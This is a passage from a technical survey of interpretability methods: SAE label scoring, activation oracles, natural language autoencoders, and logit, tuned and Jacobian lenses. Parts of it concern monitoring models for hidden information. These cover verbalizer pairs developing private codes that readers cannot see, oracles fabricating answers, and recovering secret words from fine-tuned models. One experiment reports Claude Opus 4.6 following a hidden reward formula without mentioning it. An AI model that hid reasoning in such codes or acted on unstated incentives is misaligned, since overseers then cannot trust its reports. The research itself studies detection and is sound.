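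Adding an equal number of passages where the feature does not fire helps, but it creates a less obvious problem. Suppose a label applies to 90% of the tokens where a feature fires and 5% of the tokens where it does not, and the feature fires on 1 token in 10,000.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where the feature fires | 100 | 100 |
| Firings the label catches | 90 | 90 |
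| Tokens where the feature is silent | 100 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 5 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 0.18% |

The label is right 92.5% of the time on the balanced test, yet in ordinary text only about 0.2% of the tokens it flags are correct. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

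These numbers are invented, but the feature's rarity is realistic. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of passages. For half the flagged tokens in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. A test with 100 silent tokens can't confirm a rate that low, because a label with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

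Balanced accuracy and AUROC can therefore be used to compare two labels, but neither measures how often a label would be right in use. Using a label to describe when a feature fires requires knowing the label's false-alarm rate on a large sample of ordinary text. The test passages where the feature does not fire should also include near misses, because random text seldom contains "stop" and so hardly tests whether "the word *stop*" is too broad a label. EleutherAI suggested taking test passages from features with similar directions. It also asked a model to write ten passages that fit a label, and for a substantial share of labels the passages did not make the feature fire.

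### Labels from a feature's effect on outputs

Some features activate on text with no apparent pattern but clearly affect what the model writes next. EleutherAI found one in Pythia that fired on punctuation and on function words such as prepositions. Llama could not label it from the passages that activated it. The team then multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, which shows the tokens the feature makes more likely. The top tokens were "her", "she" and "herself", and Llama revised its label to mention female pronouns.

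A label based on a feature's inputs can disagree with one based on its outputs, because the input label describes the SAE's encoder and the output label describes its decoder. Later layers also transform whatever the decoder direction adds, so an accurate account of when a feature fires may not predict its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but a label based on inputs would be the same in both cases.

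Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring to test labels of outputs. They let the model continue a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature altered, and ask how much more probable the label $z$ seems to a scorer after it reads the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Changing a feature strongly enough can make a model repeat one word forever. That effect is easy to describe but uninformative, so features are compared only at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifts the model's output probabilities. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of these features made the model write words related to reputation, although its input label had a detection score of only 0.6. A low score on inputs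 is therefore not enough reason to discard a feature, particularly when looking for features to steer with.

### Scores that change when the test changes

Researchers also use label scores to decide which type of SAE is most interpretable. This works only if the scores depend more on the SAE than on incidental choices in the pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, by varying the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models. The type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variation, in a case where the text collection explained 50%.

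They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their relative scores when the test changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score on one test says almost nothing about its score on the next. The results for Apertus-8B on three of the four scores were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
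|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

When passages were redrawn from the same text collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the ten best from another draw about as much as expected by chance. Scores can reasonably differ between collections, since a feature for computer code should look different on Wikipedia, but redrawing from the same collection should change little. This instability was hard to see in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady. On Pythia, for example, the average detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four text collections.

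Fuzzing matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' test, but in the 2026 study it was the only score sensitive to rewording alone. The two groups used different models, prompts and features, so both results may be correct. The 2026 study used one scorer and one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition, so its percentages are approximate. It recommends repeating the scoring with new passages before ranking features or comparing SAEs, which takes little extra work.

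### One label for many features

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 features.

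McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the label supplies 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits equal a choice among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features. Someone who reads that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" therefore learns less about which feature it uses than the phrase implies.

Detection scores can't reveal this, because they test one feature at a time. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they must receive the same score, however well the label distinguishes them. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For each feature, the tester finds the features that fire on the most similar texts. It pairs the original feature with each of these and collects passages where only one of the two fires. The scorer then uses the original feature's label to pick out the passages where that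 feature fires. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, against another plural-noun feature. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet run it at scale.

The 82.1% figure shouldn't be applied to whole dictionaries, because many of the features come from the same area of grammar, which makes shared labels more likely. A model may also well represent plural nouns separately in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared more often than the experts' labels but did not measure this.

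### Agents that test competing labels

An explainer that writes one label from one set of passages cannot discover its mistakes. OpenAI's team had already improved scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent to test and revise labels repeatedly. The agent starts with one or more candidate labels. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and records the results. It then ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and writes new labels to address the weaknesses it found.

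One Gemma 2 feature had the one-shot label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which that label didn't mention. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, so the agent reported both and marked the feature as having more than one meaning.

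The overall gain is harder to judge. With up to four rounds of revision, one of the revised labels ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But four revised labels were ranked against one original. If all five were equally good and their rankings were independent, a revised label would come first 80% of the time by chance, which is close to the results for Gemini and Claude and well above the result for GPT-4o mini. The revised labels often resembled one another, which lowers the rate expected by chance, so the results don't rule out a real improvement. Comparing the agent's final label directly with the original would be more informative. The loop cost about $6,000 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with about $200 for a single label per feature.

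The same system can look for features when the user has only a topic in mind. It compares activations on different groups of prompts and keeps features that fire much more on one group. For Semitic languages, this first pass returned 3,394 candidates, and a language model kept six after checking them for relevance.

### Models trained to write labels

The methods above use general-purpose models as explainers. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, instead train a model for the job and let it read the feature's decoder direction $v$ directly. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the explainer's second layer they add the direction to the activation $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

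$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. The explainer then writes several candidate labels for each feature in a new set. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the model under study processes them. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer, a weaker one becomes the rejected answer, and further training makes the explainer favour the preferred answer. They run two rounds of this process.

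They then measured how often texts written from a label made the feature fire. These are the percentages at one of the two layers they tested in each model:

| Source of the label | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5, one-shot | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one-shot | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

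The trained explainer beats the default labels by 16 to 25 points and the best one-shot label by 3 to 9. For two of the three models, using a stronger general-purpose explainer would have achieved most of the improvement. The test also resembles the training reward, which favours the trained explainer. That reward depends only on the strongest activation, so a label that names just one of a feature's several triggers can still get the maximum reward.

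The training seems to make labels more specific. He and colleagues measured how often features with dissimilar directions received similar labels, and found rates of 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The labels still described a feature's inputs better than its outputs. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, they described what activates a feature well but became steadily worse at describing its effect on the model's output.

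*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) also injects the decoder direction but trains only on existing labels, filtered for quality. The trained model can label a new dictionary without running a large text collection through the SAE. With 48,000 training examples, the version based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agreed with the reference label for 52% of unseen features at layer 16, compared with under 2% before training. Agreement reached 64% on a second SAE for the same layer, with no further training. It was much lower for smaller models and deeper layers. With 12,000 examples, agreement fell from 48% at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model to about 25% at layer 53, and was 4% at layer 22 of the 1-billion-parameter model.

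Agreement with the reference labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a language model wrote those labels from activating passages. In one case the reference label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", the word on which the feature consistently fired most strongly.

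## Translating activations directly into text

For each token, an SAE gives a list of labelled features that someone still has to combine into an interpretation. The list cannot include concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary. A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it, or answers questions about it, in ordinary text, without needing a dictionary. SAEExplainer and SAEVerbalizer do this for single feature directions. Whole activations are harder to describe because each one mixes many concepts and there is no set of correct descriptions to train on.

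### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this shortage in 2024 with LatentQA, which uses activations whose content the researchers planted themselves. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target model some attribute, along with a question and answer about that attribute. For example, the prompt might tell an assistant to be formal, the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer "Formal and professional". The researchers record the target model's activations as it processes the prompt, then fine-tune the verbalizer to give the answer when it receives the activations and the question. In some examples the activations come only from the conversation after the control prompt, so the verbalizer has to infer the prompt from its effects.

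Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a broader mix of questions and named them activation oracles. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers rescale each activation as SAEExplainer does its feature directions, then add it at its placeholder in an early layer of the oracle. One oracle can therefore accept activations, differences between activations, and SAE features without recalibration.

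The training data came in three kinds:

| Kind of data | What the target model reads | What the oracle must answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | A conversation with an instruction about the assistant's character or limits | Questions about the assistant, such as its tone | The instruction |
| Classification | A review, a sentence or a factual statement | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the statement is true | Labels in existing datasets |
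| Context prediction | Web text or chat | The 1 to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any body of text can supply more training examples. The full training set had about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could report information that appears nowhere in the prompt. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time after a single question, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Adding more kinds of training data usually helped, and oracles trained only on the system-prompt questions were more sensitive to the training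 settings. On another task, guessing which gender a model assumed its user was, their accuracy fell from 91% with the best learning rate to 65% with the second best.

### Why the wording of a question matters

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests a possible answer, which an oracle can turn into a plausible reply even if it finds nothing relevant in the activation. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about a memorable brand name. The oracles were trained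 on a single question-and-answer dataset, which probably made them more sensitive to wording and more likely to fabricate answers.

An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles came from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Context prediction trains this skill. The oracle is a capable language model, so it can also reason from the recovered words to a conclusion that the target model never reached. Other answers were too vague to be wrong, and the oracles confidently invented details when pressed for specifics.

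To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of fictional people and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35%. The post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports another favourable result, in which an oracle detected that a model had been steered very weakly towards talking like a pirate before a language model reading the output could see any difference.

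Oracles rarely express doubt because their training never rewards it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to have the oracle score each answer on a list prepared in advance, which also raised accuracy but only works if the investigator can list the possible answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) instead changed how oracles are trained. It used text written by the target model and questions that could be answered from the activations but not from nearby text alone. These changes reduced vagueness and invention by a modest but statistically significant amount.

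### The round trip of a natural language autoencoder

Investigators often don't know what to ask, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA needs no questions or known answers, so it can be trained on activations from any text. Its verbalizer describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

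Both models start as copies of the target model. The target reads some text, and the researchers record the activation $h$ of one token at a middle-to-late layer and scale it to length one. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages $z$. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer where $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a learned linear map plus a constant vector turns its activation at the last token into the estimate $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error:

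$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, because it has never received a late-layer activation as an embedding. In early experiments, some runs that started this way ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that stops at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation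 at the stopping point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. This stage brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

The two halves then train together by different methods. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so it can learn by ordinary regression, with each step adjusting its weights to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text, and the error can't pass back through the choice of words in the same way. For the open models, the team used GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, the average is 0.30, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first two, whose errors are below average.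 A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started model helps keep the text readable.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

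### Looking for hidden codes and false details

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. For example, an odd choice of synonym could carry information that no human reader would notice. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their passages, then ran the reconstructor on the results. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removes information, so the larger drop isn't good evidence of a code.

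Explanations also became more informative as the FVE rose. On five tests in which the researchers knew what the activation should contain, scores improved for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. Writing quality declined over the same period.

Generated explanations can contain confabulations, which are specific claims that are false. The rate of false claims about the text stayed substantial and roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims from many explanations and check them against the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often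 than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation correctly gave the Joseon dynasty as the subject but also named a source that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were still related to the text.

The team also ran the NLA on each text's last ten tokens and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse by more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim this way. In practice, they read explanations for recurring themes and use other methods to check whatever seems important. All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text, so they do not measure how often an explanation is right about what the model is planning or believes.

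### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Steering provides a way to test a claim about the model. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written a word of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

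$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the edit strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the vector might just have made that word more likely everywhere. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, and steered only at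 that token. Odd answers became much more common, and every answer was still a number. A random vector had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about which numbers earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice but question the word "belief". The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers earn a penalty. The same result would follow if the state represented the instructions or were a tendency towards certain outputs.

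### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the reconstruction score itself. They imagine an explanation that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore score well by identifying the right activation, even if its account of the activation's role is false.

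The reward experiment showed that the words of the second part can affect the reconstruction. But the evidence that the edit meant something came from steering the model, not from the score, which would have been just as high for any other words that led to the same vector. The warm start adds to the worry because it taught the verbalizer to write about a model's "thinking" using summaries by a model that saw only the text. Its fluent statements about inner states are therefore partly a matter of style.

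*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well explanations can be matched to their activations, and how well true explanations can be told from false ones. The study used the reconstructor from a public natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to turn two competing explanations into vectors, then checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The original explanation was closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Another model then changed a single claim in the original, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original was closer than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

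The angle between the reconstructed and real activations shows why. These are the average increases in that angle after each change:

| Change to the explanation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One false claim, other wording kept | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different activation | 23.86° |

Rewording a true explanation affected the reconstructor about 30 times as much as inserting a false claim, but even rewording had little effect. In a separate test, the typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the one produced from another activation's explanation. A private vocabulary therefore does not explain the NLA's poor result on false claims.

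The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations and one NLA. It also depends on treating the original explanation as true. NLAs often confabulate, so some comparisons may have set one false claim against another, which would push the result towards 50%. But the test favored the NLA, because the judge could compare each explanation with the real activation and a human reader can't. Every altered claim was about the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well an NLA would do on claims about plans or intentions.

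Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, had independently built a similar pair of models for Qwen3-8B and noticed the same gap. From a description alone, his reconstructor picked out the right activation among 1,000 with 95.7% accuracy. Yet a description could keep the structure of a scene and replace the details. For a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that high retrieval accuracy mostly confirms that the round trip works. On six classification tasks, linear probes on the activations always beat a language model that read the descriptions. In one arithmetic test with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit from the activation every time, but the verbalizer included it in only 52% of descriptions, so it often left out information that the activation contained.

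An explanation can also score well by quoting the text instead of describing the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for their NLAs. An FVE in that range is therefore weak evidence that an explanation contains any information beyond the text.

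*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) checked individual claims on a larger scale. It replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a public Qwen2.5-7B NLA with a false alternative and measured the drop in reconstruction quality. Only about 2% of the changes caused a clear drop. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses real dependence. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing did not, so reconstruction quality seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

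Dingeto found private codes in small artificial settings, where he knew the exact content of every activation. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor learned to depend on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair responded to true claims but not to most of this false wording, which shows that the code was specific to the pair. Paraphrase tests on the Claude NLAs found little sign of this problem. The artificial setting may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason to test new NLAs with a separate reconstructor as well as with paraphrases.

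Šekrst and Geld would still use NLAs, but they suggest reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and treating the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. The edit-and-steer method is a quick way to do this. If changing a claim leaves the reconstruction the same, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction changes, the investigator can steer the model with the difference vector and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the claim implies. This test is hardest to apply to hidden goals and strategic deception, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

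### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing respond with tests that resemble an auditor's questions and have known answers. One group tests knowledge that Qwen3-8B seems to have but reports badly: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately after reading NLA explanations of its own activations than after reading the document. A stronger reader may need less help, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when both read only the document.

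Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA explanations reveal the cause of an error. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the misleading mark and ran the question again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the mark had caused the error. A judge had to determine whether it had from the NLA explanation alone. This comes closer to testing what Šekrst and Geld care about than checking claims about the text does, because the answer depends on how the model would have behaved without the mark.

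Bazzani and Mossing also changed the NLA itself. A standard NLA reads one token's activation at one layer and misses information held elsewhere. Their version reads the token's activations from 28 layers, plus a learned weighted average of activations at earlier positions. It still reconstructs only one layer, because reconstructing more brought no clear benefit.

They then added a short final phase of training to reduce false claims. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each explanation with the preceding text and with several sampled continuations, and gives it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward becomes

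$$r = -\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $\beta$ is set so that the judge's score accounts for about half the variation in reward. Specific, correct claims earn the most, and false ones lose heavily. After 50 steps, claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the experimenters had injected by steering, but Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful loss.

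Keeping the judge throughout training worked less well, because it reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vague. For an announcement about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the NLA with constant supervision described it only as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The short phase largely avoided this problem, with the vagueness score going from 3.2 before it to 3.6 after.

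Under its instructions, the judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. The training therefore reduces the false claims that a reader could already catch from the text. It may make the verbalizer more careful in general, but the results don't show this. The new recipe improved most scores, but not the score on the test of whether a misleading mark had caused an error. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

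Longer training did not solve the problem and sometimes made things worse. Every score rose steeply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, recovery of secret words and injected concepts mostly kept improving. But two scores fell even though reconstruction was still improving, one for a book's historical period and one for whether explanations mention a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. Explanations have limited space, so training may replace facts that interest an auditor with others that improve reconstruction more. Using the FVE alone to decide when to stop training can therefore result in a worse tool.

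Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the computation needed for long transcripts by averaging the activations over a stretch of tokens and describing the average. The best length depended on what they were looking for. Secret words showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's reply, so any averaging diluted them. Signs that the model represented a record as invented were spread across the invented passage, so averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage.

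*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also trains for accuracy, but it splits the work into two stages. One model turns the activation into text before any question is asked, so it can't build its output around the question, as an oracle can. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way read the activations of larger models better than verbalizers built from those larger models did.

### Describing the difference between two models

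A typical explanation of an activation mostly repeats the prompt's content. Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt removes much of this shared content and leaves what fine-tuning changed. Karvonen and colleagues gave these differences to oracles that had never trained on them. The oracles could often identify the kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was on a different subject. They did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

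Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did the same with NLAs. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a secret word, and the NLA's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on differences improved the results on models that the NLA had not seen in training. An NLA also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining, so an investigator can train one NLA and use it on several variants, though reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model.

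### Making the model itself easier to check

Dingeto's solution is to change the target model instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, chooses some content in advance and trains the model to keep that content readable by a linear probe. During training, small linear classifiers read the activations at one layer and predict the chosen content, and their error becomes part of the model's loss:

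$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The classifiers read numbers directly, so a private code has no text to develop in. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision. In the artificial settings, new NLAs trained on the modified model almost always stated the chosen content correctly, and the private codes disappeared.

The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to record whether each had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer stated that one of these words was present, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% for a verbalizer on an ordinary version of the model. A separate probe could now detect most of the false claims, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. Dingeto also simulated an attacker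 who inserted false words into an explanation, choosing those that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance.

With 64 words, the extra training did not measurably reduce the model's language ability, but with 512 words it raised the prediction loss by 0.14–0.20 nats, the unit for loss based on natural logarithms. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. The developer must therefore know in advance what will need checking, which removes much of the NLA's advantage for open-ended investigation. The developer also has to keep the classifiers in place during later training, because without them the content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

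## Tracing how internal states lead to words

A description of an activation may be correct without explaining what the activation does. Lenses and attribution graphs start from the model's output instead. A lens takes an activation and lists the words it makes the model more likely to produce. An attribution graph maps the steps that led the model to a particular word.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

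A model's output matrix, $W_U$, turns its final vector into token scores. Vectors from the middle layers have the same length, so a researcher can also apply $W_U$ to them and see which tokens score highest. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed this method, the logit lens, in 2020.

The logit lens assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where few updates remain, but it can be badly wrong earlier. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and $W_U$ maps the first to "Mars" and the second to "general", but a middle layer stores Mars in the second. The logit lens then decodes the middle layer's activation (0, 1) as "general". If the later layers add twice the second number to the first and set the second to zero, the final activation is (2, 0) and the model outputs "Mars".

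*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) presents the tuned lens, which corrects the reading at each layer with a matrix and a constant vector, fitted to bring it as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

However, predicting the output early can hide the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested both lenses on a prompt that the model could answer with "red" only by first working out "Mars". On their scale, which numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens did show "Mars" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such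 as "vah" and "valea". In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per small increase in the $j$-th number of an earlier one. In the Mars example, the table is

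$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so multiplying the activation by $J$ before applying $W_U$ gives the right word. In a real model the table differs from one text to another, because the later layers are not linear. The J-lens uses an average over prompts, over positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the text:

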